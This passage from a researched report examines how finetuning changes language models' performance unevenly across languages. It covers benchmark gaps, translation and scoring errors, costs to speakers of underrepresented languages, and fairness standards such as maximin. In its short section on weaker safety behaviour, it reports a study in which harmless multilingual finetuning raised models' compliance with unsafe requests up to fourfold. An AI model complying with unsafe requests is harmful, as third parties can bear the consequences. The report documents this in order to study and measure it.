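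A developer can treat checkpoints with nearly equal mean scores as tied, then compare them with each other and with the starting model in each language. It is more practical to reject a checkpoint when there is strong evidence of a loss in some language than to reject it for any drop in a measured score. In a test of 20 languages, the stricter rule would rule out almost every checkpoint by chance alone. How much average performance is worth giving up to avoid a loss in one language is partly an ethical question.

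The final score should come from different questions than those used to choose the checkpoint. The highest of many noisy scores is probably due partly to luck, so the chosen checkpoint will tend to score lower on new questions. Choosing a checkpoint this way can also only guard against losses in languages that are in the validation set.

Measures of inequality can also guide decisions before training. Khanuja and colleagues used theirs to decide how to divide a fixed budget for labelled examples among languages. At each step, their method gives the next example to the language where it should do most to raise the speaker-weighted score and lower the Gini coefficient, weighting the two equally. The method must first estimate how examples in each language affect scores in all the others.

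### Languages that no test covers

Global-MMLU, a translated knowledge test, covers 42 languages, while Google's Gemma 3 models support more than 140. Finetuning could badly damage performance in any of the other hundred or so without affecting the published scores. Researchers often assume that the tested languages represent the rest.

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, checked this by machine-translating four tests into 198 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of each model's pretraining data and compared the average for the languages in the original test with the average for the full set. These are some results for the lower-resource group, those with less than 0.1% of the data:

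| Model and test | Languages in the original test | Full set of languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, XCOPA | 66.4 | 61.7 | −4.7 |
| BLOOMz, XCOPA | 63.0 | 54.3 | −8.7 |
| BLOOMz, XStoryCloze | 79.4 | 64.5 | −14.9 |
| Aya, XCOPA | 82.8 | 79.8 | −3.0 |
| Aya, XStoryCloze | 85.5 | 86.4 | +0.9 |
| Aya, XNLI | 73.5 | 75.5 | +2.0 |

In XStoryCloze, a model chooses the right ending to a story, and in XNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another. According to the paper's introduction, the usual choice of languages overestimates performance in lower-resource languages by up to 4 points, but several of the overestimates in its results are larger. On two of Aya's three tests, the original languages slightly underestimated this performance. The bias therefore depends on the model and the test, and no standard correction would remove it.

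Some of the overestimate may come from the translations. The translation system scored 52.5 for higher-resource languages and 46.1 for lower-resource ones on a measure of overlap with human translations. Languages that the test designers did not select may have received the worst translations, which would lower the model's scores in those languages regardless of its ability.

BLOOMz scores 54.3% on XCOPA, where each question has two options and guessing would give 50%. When a model starts this close to the guessing rate, finetuning could destroy what little ability it has in those languages and move the score by only a few points. A flat score in this range is therefore not evidence that finetuning did no damage.

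Machine translation offers a cheap way to test languages that have no test. In Rajaee and colleagues' results, scores on human and machine translations differed by about 2.6 points on average, but some differences were much larger. Aya's story-ending score fell from 94 to 86 in Burmese and from 90 to 82 in Russian, a language with plenty of text. Rajaee and colleagues also tried using another language model to help remove badly translated questions. They say this usually narrowed the difference, but in their table it narrowed in 12 of 35 cases, stayed the same in 19 and widened in four.

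### Errors in translation and scoring

Human translations contain errors as well. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, produced the corrected MGSM mentioned earlier after noticing that strong models did strangely badly in French. In one English problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the price, but in the German version each additional glass does, which changes the answer. The researchers also reworded 22 of the 250 English problems, mostly because more than one answer was defensible.

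Scoring errors distorted the results about as much as translation errors did. The scoring program handled only English number formats, so it misread "2.000", which a French answer might use for two thousand. On the original test, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Reading numbers correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The English score rose by only two points, so the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Weaker models kept larger gaps. On the corrected test, GPT OSS 20B still scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

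These errors mostly cancel out in a study of finetuning, unlike in a comparison of languages, because a mistranslated question is equally wrong before and after finetuning. They still make the test less sensitive. If 8% of the questions are unanswerable, a real fall of ten points on the others appears as a fall of about nine points overall.

A scoring error may not cancel out between scores from before and after finetuning, because finetuning can change how a model writes its answers. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the old scoring program could not read. It scored 45.2% on the original questions with that program and 86.4% with a better one. If finetuning on Bengali text led a model to use those numerals, the old program could show a loss of about 40 points where there was none. Finetuning that led the model to use international digits could produce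 an equally large false gain.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied machine-translated tests in European languages. They found that translation errors were associated with accuracy about six to eight points lower, after controlling for whether the model could answer the English original and for faults in the English itself. In one Slovene maths problem, the translation changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong. The errors changed absolute scores more than the ranking of models. This suggests that a flawed translation can still help a developer choose between two finetunes, although it is a poor measure of how far Slovene lags behind English.

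Finding the errors automatically is difficult. Thellmann and colleagues asked professional translators and several language models to mark mistakes in the same 225 passages. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.55 out of 1 for agreement with the translators, and the next best scored 0.23. The disagreement was partly about where an error begins and ends, and partly about what counts as an error.

Translations by language models can also make a test too easy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* gave 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The averages were:

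| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (inference) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Models scored higher on tests translated by a language model than on human translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, the apparent gap to English shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1 when the language model's translations were used. This is probably because such translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for models than text written by a person. Errors in the human translations could account for part of the difference.

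Much of the multilingual training data in the experiments above is machine-translated from English. A model finetuned on such data may improve more on text translated from English than on the language people write. Testing it on translated questions would then overstate the benefit, so at least part of the test should consist of text that native speakers wrote.

### Questions tied to one place

A question about American law translated into Swahili still tests knowledge of American law, so a finetune could preserve a model's score on such questions while damaging its knowledge of Kenya or Tanzania. INCLUDE avoids this problem by using questions written in each language and based on regional knowledge. These questions differ between languages, so a score of 70 in one and 60 in another may only mean that the second set is harder. Comparing scores in the same language before and after finetuning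 is still valid because the questions are the same.

A lower score on a regional test may also have little to do with language. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models' mistakes on INCLUDE came mainly from missing facts. On translated competition maths, most mistakes came from faulty reasoning or calculation. Models seldom misunderstood the question. If finetuning lowers a Swahili score on either test, the developer should therefore check the English score too, because a similar fall in both suggests general damage to reasoning or knowledge.

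Every question in these tests also has one right answer, which makes the tests easy to mark. They can't show whether finetuning has made a model's Swahili stilted, rude or too dependent on English turns of phrase. Native speakers would have to judge that, without knowing which answers came from which model.

### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes a table of its current models' scores in 15 of the 42 Global-MMLU languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The Yoruba figure drops from one model to the next, reaching 87.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5, while the Spanish figure is above 98% for all four models. The table lets a customer choosing a cheaper model see that performance relative to English falls far more in Yoruba than in Spanish.

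The table can't show a loss from finetuning because it has no earlier scores for comparison. It also has no absolute scores or margins of error. If a new version did 5% worse in every language, including English, every percentage in the table would stay the same. The scores also leave out the up to 1.7% of questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. That share is small, but for Claude Fable 5.2 it is as large as the reported gap between Yoruba and English, and users would count an unanswered question as a failure.

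Developers also publish results in the system cards that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on Global-MMLU, INCLUDE and the Indian-language test MILU, and notes that output quality varies by language. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gave MMLU results in different languages. MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a language-industry trade article, reported that these results were only marginally better than those of some existing OpenAI models, and in places slightly worse. Such declines can't be attributed to finetuning, since two releases may differ in pretraining and many other ways.

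Peter and colleagues note that the developers of Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also report MGSM results. On the corrected version of MGSM, the strongest models they examined scored at least 98% in every language, so the test can no longer show which languages benefit from further training. It could still show a collapse, but it can miss a loss on harder material, as it did for the Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning in Swahili.

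Developers already report uncertainty in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for some of its safety tests and describes a decline on one of them as not statistically significant. Doing the same for language scores would take little extra work, because the developer already has the model's answer to each question.

### A minimum report

To reveal losses, a report on a finetuned model needs each language's scores before and after finetuning, on the finetuning task and at least one other task, with a margin of error for each change. Part of such a report for finetune A might look like this, with 1,000 questions per language in each test. The on-task scores come from the earlier example, and all the figures are invented.

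| Language and test | Before | After | Answers lost | Answers gained | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, on-task | 80.0 | 90.0 | 30 | 130 | +10.0 ± 2.4 |
| Swahili, on-task | 48.0 | 49.0 | 70 | 80 | +1.0 ± 2.4 |
| Yoruba, on-task | 40.0 | 36.0 | 90 | 50 | −4.0 ± 2.3 |
| English, off-task | 85.0 | 84.5 | 35 | 30 | −0.5 ± 1.6 |
| Swahili, off-task | 60.0 | 56.0 | 80 | 40 | −4.0 ± 2.1 |
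| Yoruba, off-task | 50.0 | 49.0 | 60 | 50 | −1.0 ± 2.1 |

Performance in Yoruba clearly fell on the finetuning task. Swahili's small gain on that task could be due to chance, but its performance clearly fell on the other task, a loss that a report limited to the finetuning task would not have included. The columns of lost and gained answers let readers recalculate the margins or apply a stricter standard.

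The developer should also state who or what translated the questions, how the program parsed the answers, how many training runs the figures cover, and what share of answers were finished and in the user's language. If another finetune was feasible, the table should include its scores too, because readers otherwise can't see missed gains. The report should list the supported languages that the developer didn't test.

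## Who bears the cost

A finetuned model that has lost four points in Yoruba harms nobody until an organisation deploys it. People must then use it in Yoruba, or the organisation must apply it to text they wrote in Yoruba, and somebody must rely on the result. The number of additional wrong answers that somebody relies on is roughly

N × r × (S − F)

where N is the number of requests the system handles in the language, r is the share of answers that somebody relies on, and S and F are the accuracies of the starting and finetuned models. Suppose a service receives 10,000 Yoruba questions a month, people act on a quarter of the answers, and accuracy falls from 40% to 36%. They will act on about 100 more wrong answers each month. This assumes that real questions resemble the test and that people trust wrong answers as often as right ones, so it is only a rough guide.

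The net loss also understates how many people the change affects. In the sample report for finetune A, 90 of 1,000 Yoruba answers went from right to wrong and 50 went from wrong to right. At that rate, 10,000 questions would produce 900 new errors and 500 new correct answers, mostly for different people. Even a finetune that didn't change the Yoruba score could leave some Yoruba speakers worse off.

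### Users and people judged by the system

Wrong answers directly harm the users who ask in their own language. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, cites average accuracy about 45 points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. It also cites a finding that ChatGPT recognises only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Both figures show a general gap between languages and don't isolate the effect of finetuning. The 45-point gap comes from an older benchmark, and the World Bank notes that recent models do increasingly well in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali.

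Many people are exposed to such gaps. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. This evidence concerns the general gap between languages and can't show how many people finetuning has harmed.

Other people never chose the system that evaluates their writing. A platform may use a language model to remove abusive posts, or a bank may use one to look for fraud in customers' messages. Someone who has already posted in Swahili can't avoid the problem by switching to English, and may not know that a model processed the post.

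A small loss of accuracy can do a lot of harm to this group. Suppose a moderation model checks 100,000 Swahili posts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Before finetuning, it catches 800 of the abusive posts and wrongly removes 1% of the 99,000 harmless ones, or 990. If the finetuned model still catches 800 but wrongly removes 2% of the harmless posts, the number of wrongful removals doubles to 1,980, while overall accuracy falls by only one point, from 98.8% to 97.8%.

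Dialects make such errors more likely, because people often post in a dialect while developers train and test models on the formal language. In a study that the World Bank cites, replacing one key word in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent lowered a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%, and another model's from 90% to about 55%. The test was designed to expose weaknesses, so it doesn't give the error rate on ordinary posts. It too measures a general gap between language varieties, not the effect of finetuning.

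Bilingual users can avoid the loss by switching to English. Under finetune A, someone who speaks both English and Yoruba well and always asks in English gains ten points, while a neighbour who speaks only Yoruba loses four. But asking in a second language can be harder, especially for someone who has to describe symptoms or a legal problem. Switching also reduces the number of Yoruba requests the developer sees, which the developer may mistake for a lack of demand.

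Some people may stop using AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) used a regression to separate the effect of language from social, economic and demographic differences between countries. It estimated that the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower than expected in countries with lower-resource languages. If the expected share were 10%, the actual share would be 8%. The formula above would count fewer wrong answers in such a country because N is smaller, even though people who stop using a service may be worse off.

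Language probably explains only a small part of the difference in AI use between rich and poor countries. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones in May 2025. A 20% reduction is small compared with a fifty-fold difference, though the two studies measure different things. Mahler and colleagues also point to a lack of digital skills and the price of mobile data. In poorer countries, a five-gigabyte package costs more than 15% of an average person's total budget.

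### Cases in health, education and public services

To trace a person's harm to finetuning, an investigator would need the model's scores in that person's language before and after finetuning, which developers seldom publish, and a record of what happened to the person, which researchers seldom collect. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. No published case from 2025 or 2026 seems to link finetuning that weakened a model in one language to harm to a particular person.

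One frequently repeated health example is hypothetical, not a documented incident. A Gates Foundation report from September 2026 describes a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. According to the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026), a model trained on unrepresentative data might translate this as her having "thrown away water". Such an error could delay urgent care, but its supposed cause is the training data in general, not finetuning specifically.

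Some older failed deployments have documented consequences, but language did not cause those failures. Clinics in Thailand tried a Google Health tool that screens photographs for an eye complication of diabetes. The World Bank recounts that the tool rejected more than 20% of the nurses' images because the lighting differed from that in its training data. The nurses went back to reading patients' written histories. When the disease looked unlikely, they sent the person home rather than to a specialist far away. A model that works poorly in Yoruba could similarly shift work and risk onto nurses and patients.

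Harm also depends on how well people can judge the advice they receive. The World Bank describes a trial in which small business owners in Kenya used an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant improved the results of businesses that were already doing well and worsened those of businesses that lacked the practices to use it well. The trial did not compare languages, but it suggests that the same wrong answer may harm some users much more than others.

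Some public services may never open because language models handle the local language poorly. The World Bank identifies a lack of local-language support, along with a lack of skills and connectivity, as a central barrier to AI that deals directly with the public, especially in poorer countries. Better finetuning might remove part of that barrier, but the finding is about a general shortage of language support rather than finetuning in particular.

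Education may soon provide more direct evidence. Gates Foundation's *Fab AI Foundation* (2026) records a 29-month grant of about $4.0 million, made in July 2026, to finetune small open models for classrooms in Sub-Saharan Africa. Testing the models in each classroom language before and after finetuning could show whether pupils had gained or lost from it. The grant's published purpose does not mention such tests.

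### More tokens for the same content

Speakers of some languages also pay more for each answer. Most paid services charge by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, typically starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages remain split into several tokens.

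*MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) describes several ways a tokenizer can put languages other than English at a disadvantage. Gemma 2 has six separate tokens for variants of "hello", which take up vocabulary space that fragments of other languages could have used. A rule that splits off the "'d" in English contractions such as "I'd" before merging also breaks the Turkish "Türkiye'de" ("in Turkey") into three pieces. Letters in many non-Latin scripts take several bytes each, so the tokenizer needs extra merges to form a single letter.

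Finetuned models normally keep the tokenizer of the starting model. The higher token count is therefore a general language gap that finetuning inherits. But finetuning can change the cost of a correct answer, since

tokens per correct answer = tokens per answer / accuracy

Suppose an answer takes 500 tokens in English and 1,000 in Yoruba. With the accuracies from the earlier example, a customer would pay for this many tokens per correct answer:

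| Language | Starting model | Finetune A |
|---|---|---|
| English | 625 | 556 |
| Yoruba | 2,500 | 2,778 |
| Yoruba divided by English | 4.0 | 5.0 |

After finetuning, a correct answer in Yoruba costs five times as much as one in English, up from four times, even though the tokenizer is the same.

Finetuning can also make answers longer. Li and colleagues' multilingual SFT made more Arabic responses loop, and a customer who pays by the token pays for that repetition. Even without loops, a fixed token limit leaves less room for an answer in a language that needs more tokens per sentence.

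As a remedy, Altıntaş and Raffel trained a separate tokenizer for each of 21 languages, with 8,000 tokens apiece, and combined them into a shared vocabulary of fewer than 120,000 tokens. Models with about a billion weights that used this vocabulary improved in 18 of the 21 languages and kept their English performance. However, the 21 languages don't include Swahili or Yoruba. The method also requires training a model with the new vocabulary, so a company that finetunes an existing model can't get the same benefit just by changing its training examples.

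### Who gets the larger model

The deployer pays for extra tokens and may pass the cost on through higher prices or stricter limits on use. It can also save money by routing easier questions to a small model and the rest to a larger one. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied how routing affects English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, using three pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests.

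For each question, the small model gives every possible answer a probability. Its confidence is the difference between the two highest:

m = p₁ − p₂

The router ranks all the questions by m, mixing the four languages together, and sends those with the lowest values to the larger model. Hossen and colleagues compared this with a router that sends the same share from every language. These are the averages when half of all questions go to the larger model, in percent:

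| Language | Share sent to the larger model | Accuracy with a shared ranking | Accuracy with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Bengali | 53.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Hindi | 50.9 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Urdu | 52.1 | 47.9 | 47.6 |

English speakers received the least help from the larger model because the small models were usually more confident in English. Their answers were still the most accurate, by more than nine points. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of test and model pair, but Bengali did in three and Urdu in one. In one combination, the largest and smallest shares differed by 30.3 points.

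Access to the larger model can matter a good deal. On Belebele, the reading test, the larger models scored 26 to 33 points higher on average than the small ones. Giving every language an equal share of access to the larger model had no statistically detectable effect on overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap between languages.

Hossen and colleagues did not finetune any of the models, so their results show harm from routing, not from finetuning. Finetuning could add to that harm by changing the small model's confidence. If a finetuned model became both less accurate and more confident in Yoruba, the router would send fewer Yoruba questions to the larger model even though the small model was getting more of them wrong. This is untested, but confidence was already a poor guide to accuracy on the hardest test, a shortened MMLU-ProX.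 Among the fifth of answers in which they were most confident, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time.

### Weaker safety behaviour

Finetuning itself can weaken safety behaviour, unlike the higher token count, which it does not cause. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, finetuning on harmless data in nine languages changed safety unevenly, depending on both the training and test languages. Compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold in some settings, and general ability scores did not reveal the change. The study measured the models' responses rather than harm to people, but any harm could fall on third parties who never used the model.

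### Checking answers and supplying data

An organisation that wants to prevent harm can pay staff to check the answers. Out of 1,000 answers in each language, finetune A would reduce the number that need correcting from 200 to 100 in English and raise it from 600 to 640 in Yoruba. The staff don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they may have to read all 1,000 in each language. The organisation therefore needs enough Yoruba readers to check every answer, or it must leave users to find the errors.

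A manager might buy finetune A for its higher average score, while the Yoruba-speaking staff get more work. There seem to be no measurements of this extra work. The experience of the Thai clinics shows that front-line staff can end up dealing with a model's failures, but not how much extra checking follows from finetuning in one language.

A developer that wants to improve the finetune needs data, and the available data leans heavily towards English. The World Bank finds that 61.1% of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, are in English. This figure counts data sets rather than the amount of text in them. For most African languages, researchers have less than ten hours of usable audio with a clear licence.

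Speakers of neglected languages often create the missing data themselves. Masakhane, a research community for African languages, brings together hundreds of researchers, linguists and engineers to create open data sets and models. But the World Bank notes that most community projects of this kind rely on volunteers and lack predictable long-term funding. The volunteers' unpaid hours are a burden that developers' training budgets don't include. Data in these languages is scarce regardless of finetuning, but finetuning adds to the demand when a developer needs examples in one of them to repair a loss of performance.

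Malawi's National Language Data Trust obtains data through licensing agreements rather than relying on volunteers alone. Its 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies increased the available high-quality audio in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. A preliminary estimate puts the cost below $10 an hour, including text and video. Researchers can use the data for noncommercial purposes, and a planned commercial subscription would pay the content's creators and help cover the trust's running costs.

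A community that supplies data may not keep the benefit. A developer could use Chichewa recordings and text to improve a model's Chichewa, and another company could then undo some of that improvement by finetuning the model on English customer-service conversations. Unless the second company tests the model's Chichewa after finetuning, the people who supplied the data may be the first to notice the loss.

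### The September 2026 commitment

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation and other organisations announced a commitment to improve AI for speakers of underrepresented languages. The initial 60 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane and the World Bank, along with government bodies, researchers and charities. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), they aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. They intend to create open language data, measure progress, build tools and protect users' privacy and control over their data.

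Each signatory is to contribute its own money, work or expertise. The announcement describes no common fund and sets no required amounts. Some organisations will finance projects, while others will supply data, build benchmarks or use open data in their models. A local research group could therefore contribute labour, while a large company contributes computing power or money.

Some signatories are paying for related work separately. The Gates Foundation had pledged $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming a week earlier, the Associated Press reported, but that is not the commitment's budget. In September 2025 it had awarded Masakhane about $5.0 million over 40 months for African language models and tools, according to its grant page, *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). A group including the foundation and donors from Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada had earlier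 pledged $10 million for African languages, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*. Quartz (2026) reported that a separate partnership between Anthropic and the foundation also made language access a priority.

The commitment in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* calls for benchmarks and for efforts to "ensure model-makers use them", but it does not require developers to test finetuned models. It sets no minimum accuracy, testing schedule or penalty for noncompliance. Its goal that people should be "able to use" AI in their language could also be met whether a model answers 40% or 36% of questions in that language correctly.

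Many of the experiments above finetuned Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, but neither company is among the initial signatories. Even if both joined, the commitment wouldn't cover companies that download and finetune their models unless those companies signed too. The signatories plan to work out the commitment's structure and governance over the coming year, so they could still add a requirement to test each finetuned version against its starting model.

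## When an unequal result is unfair

Finetune A from the five-language example lowers the Yoruba score by four points. Finetune B leaves the English score six points lower than A would. Speakers of either language could call the finetune that disadvantages them unfair, but they would appeal to different standards.

People disagree partly about what to compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some people treat fairness as a question of how an algorithm assesses one group relative to another. On that view, a four-point fall in every language's score would be bad but not unfair. Someone who compares each language with its own earlier score would still object to that fall.

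### Five standards

- **Equal accuracy:** a result is fairer the closer the scores in different languages are to one another.
- **Highest average:** the best model is the one with the highest mean score. The mean can count every language equally or weight each by its speakers.
- **Maximin:** the best model is the one whose lowest-scoring language scores highest.
- **No language made worse:** a finetune is acceptable only if no language scores below the starting model.
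- **Equal realisation:** a result is fair if every language reaches the same share of the score that is achievable in it. Hu and colleagues define a fair model in roughly this way.

Two of these standards require additional figures. For the average by speaker, suppose 40% of users ask in English, 20% each in Spanish and Hindi, and 10% each in Swahili and Yoruba. For equal realisation, suppose the achievable scores are 90 in English, 85 in Spanish, 68 in Hindi, 58 in Swahili and 45 in Yoruba.

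| Standard | Figure compared | Starting model | Finetune A | Finetune B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Highest score minus lowest | 40 | 54 | 43 | Starting model |
| Highest average, by language | Mean | 61.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 | A |
| Highest average, by speaker | Weighted mean | 68.4 | 74.7 | 72.3 | A |
| Maximin | Lowest score | 40 | 36 | 41 | B |
| No language made worse | Worst change | 0 | −4 | +1 | B or starting model |
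| Equal realisation | Highest share of achievable score minus lowest | 8 | 20 | 6 | B |

The criterion of equal accuracy, measured in points, ranks the starting model first, as the standard deviation did, and ranks B above A.

The average by speaker depends on who the users are. If half of them ask in Swahili, 20% in English and 10% in each of the other languages, B has the higher average, 62.5 to 61.2. Khanuja and colleagues weight languages by their speakers to measure benefit to people. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) shows how much this choice affects which languages to improve next. Weighting by speakers puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish near the top, though current technology already serves them fairly well. Counting all languages nearly equally favours those of very small communities,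 such as Warlpiri in Australia. A compromise between the two weightings favours languages such as Amharic and Yoruba.

The rule that no language may get worse excludes A but allows both B and not finetuning at all. It would also allow a finetune that raised English by 20 points and left the other four languages unchanged.

Equal realisation depends on how the developer estimates what is achievable. Hu and colleagues use the average score of existing models. Suppose existing models do badly in Swahili and Yoruba, with average scores of 85, 80, 62, 46 and 34, in the same order as before. Finetune A then scores about 106% of the average in every language, while B ranges from 99% to 121%. By this measure A is almost perfectly fair, even though it made the model worse in Yoruba.

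### The case for maximin

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, consider a researcher who has tested two models in 15 languages. One model is better in ten languages, the other in three, and they tie in two. If one model were at least as good in every language, the choice would be easy. Otherwise researchers usually pick the model with the higher average, and Choudhury and Deshpande found no paper that justified this. They give two arguments for maximin instead.

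The first is about uncertainty. A simple average is a weighted average with equal weights, and someone who uses it should be able to defend those weights. The right weights may be unknown, and they may change after release as the users change. A cautious developer can therefore judge each model by the weights that make it look worst. Those weights put everything on the model's lowest-scoring language, so

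minimum over all weights w of Σ w(L) × F(L) = minimum over all languages L of F(L)

where F(L) is the finetuned model's score in language L. The worst case is 36 for A and 41 for B, and choosing the better worst case is the same as choosing by maximin.

This argument is weaker when the developer knows something about its users. If at least half of them ask in English, the worst case for A is half English and half Yoruba, where A averages 63.0. B averages 62.5 on the same mix, so the cautious choice is now A. Choudhury and Deshpande allow developers to restrict the weights in this way, but the result is no longer plain maximin.

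Choudhury and Deshpande's second argument starts from a principle about gaps between languages. Suppose two models differ in only two languages, with the first scoring 40 and 90 and the second 45 and 70. Under this principle, the second model is better because its scores are closer together and lie between those of the first, even though one language gains 5 points and the other loses 20. They combine this principle with the rule that a model at least as good in every language is better, and with two consistency conditions. A theorem from 1976 then shows that the best model must be one that maximin would select.

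The first condition is that the choice must not depend on which language has which score. The second is that applying the same increasing function to every score must not change the choice. The second condition rules out choosing by the average. Finetune A has the higher mean, but if we write the scores as fractions and take their square roots, the mean is 0.797 for A and 0.800 for B. A still has the lowest score, so maximin still chooses B.

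Whether to accept that condition depends on how much a point of accuracy is worth. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between a system's measured performance and its real usefulness may be complex and non-linear. Adding up points across languages is risky if nobody knows that relation. But if each additional correct answer is worth about the same to whoever receives it, a developer has good reason to add the points up.

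Choudhury and Deshpande also apply maximin to published results. On XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests, a model called XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks in their comparison. By maximin, a translation-based model called MMTE would have been the better choice on three of them:

| Task | XLM-R, average | XLM-R, lowest language | MMTE, average | MMTE, lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
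| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Recognising names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

On the first task, maximin looks clearly right because it raises the worst language's score by 27.2 points and lowers the average by only 0.3. On the third, it lowers the average by 7.1 points to raise the worst language from 1.3 to 3.9, and the model would still be useless to that language's speakers. Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining such outliers before applying any of these principles, partly because a very low score may come from an unreliable test.

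Maximin can also change which language a developer finetunes on. In one set of re-examined results, finetuning on Spanish, Greek or Turkish gave the best average across languages, but finetuning on Swahili was best by maximin. Swahili had the lowest score after most of the other finetunes.

### How far the rule should go

Used alone, maximin can require unreasonable sacrifices. A finetune C that scored 42 in all five languages would rank above B because its lowest score is one point higher, even though English would fall from 84 to 42. Maximin would also rank B equal to a variant that scored 60 in Hindi instead of 66. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) describes a common fix, leximin, which compares the second-lowest scores when the lowest are tied, then the third-lowest, and so on. Leximin would rank B above that variant, but it would still rank C above B. A developer could avoid C by first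 excluding any finetune that makes a language worse than in the starting model, then applying leximin to the rest.

Choudhury and Deshpande call maximin Rawlsian, after the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The connection supports maximin less than it might seem to, because Rawls meant the principle for a larger subject. His idea of fairness concerns the basic structure of society, such as its constitution and economy, according to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026). His least advantaged group was also broader than the very worst off, according to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006). Moreover, the language with the lowest score need not have the poorest speakers, since a small, wealthy country's language may score below Hindi.

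Applying the principle to one model at a time can even defeat its purpose. Suppose a health assistant could score either 50 in Swahili and 80 in Yoruba or 52 in both, and a tutoring program could score either 80 in Swahili and 50 in Yoruba or 52 in both. Maximin favours 52 in both languages for each product, so someone who uses both products gets an average of 52 in either language. The two unequal versions would average 65 in either language. Franke discusses this general problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024). A published reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

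### Whether maximin excuses growing inequality

Other critics think that maximin permits too much inequality. Companies often build a product for English speakers first, because English data is plentiful and early users give quick feedback. They defend this by promising that everyone will benefit once the product reaches other languages. Maximin allows inequality that helps the worst off, so it seems to support this defence, even though the product may reach other languages late or never. Companies may also test a product on a representative sample of its current users. If most of those users speak English, the company will learn little about how well the product works for anyone else, and the neglect will continue. These critics would prefer a standard closer to equal accuracy.

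The first part of this objection shows how people can misuse maximin, but it doesn't refute the rule. An English-only release does nothing for the lowest-scoring language when it comes out. To justify it by maximin, a company would have to show that the release will later raise that language's score by more than some other feasible plan would. If that prediction turns out false, maximin counts against the company. A company relying on it could reasonably be expected to give a date and publish the scores.

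The complaint about testing applies to every standard, because a language left out of the test is also left out of the lowest score, the average, and any measure of equality.

The objection is stronger on a third point. Maximin gives no weight to the size of the gap, and a wide gap may do harm later. If Yoruba speakers switch to English, the developer has less Yoruba data for the next finetune, which may then be worse in Yoruba. Suppose a balanced finetune and an English-heavy one both score 41 in Yoruba today, but the next version scores 50 after the balanced finetune and 38 after the English-heavy one. Under maximin, the two are equal on today's scores, but the balanced finetune is better once the next version's scores are included.

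A supporter of maximin can accept this and apply the rule over a longer period, but that requires forecasts that developers rarely have. Choudhury and Deshpande argue that maximin will make results more equal over time, assuming that resources for all languages keep growing. The critics doubt that assumption. If it is wrong, a developer has reason to track the gap between languages as well as the lowest score.

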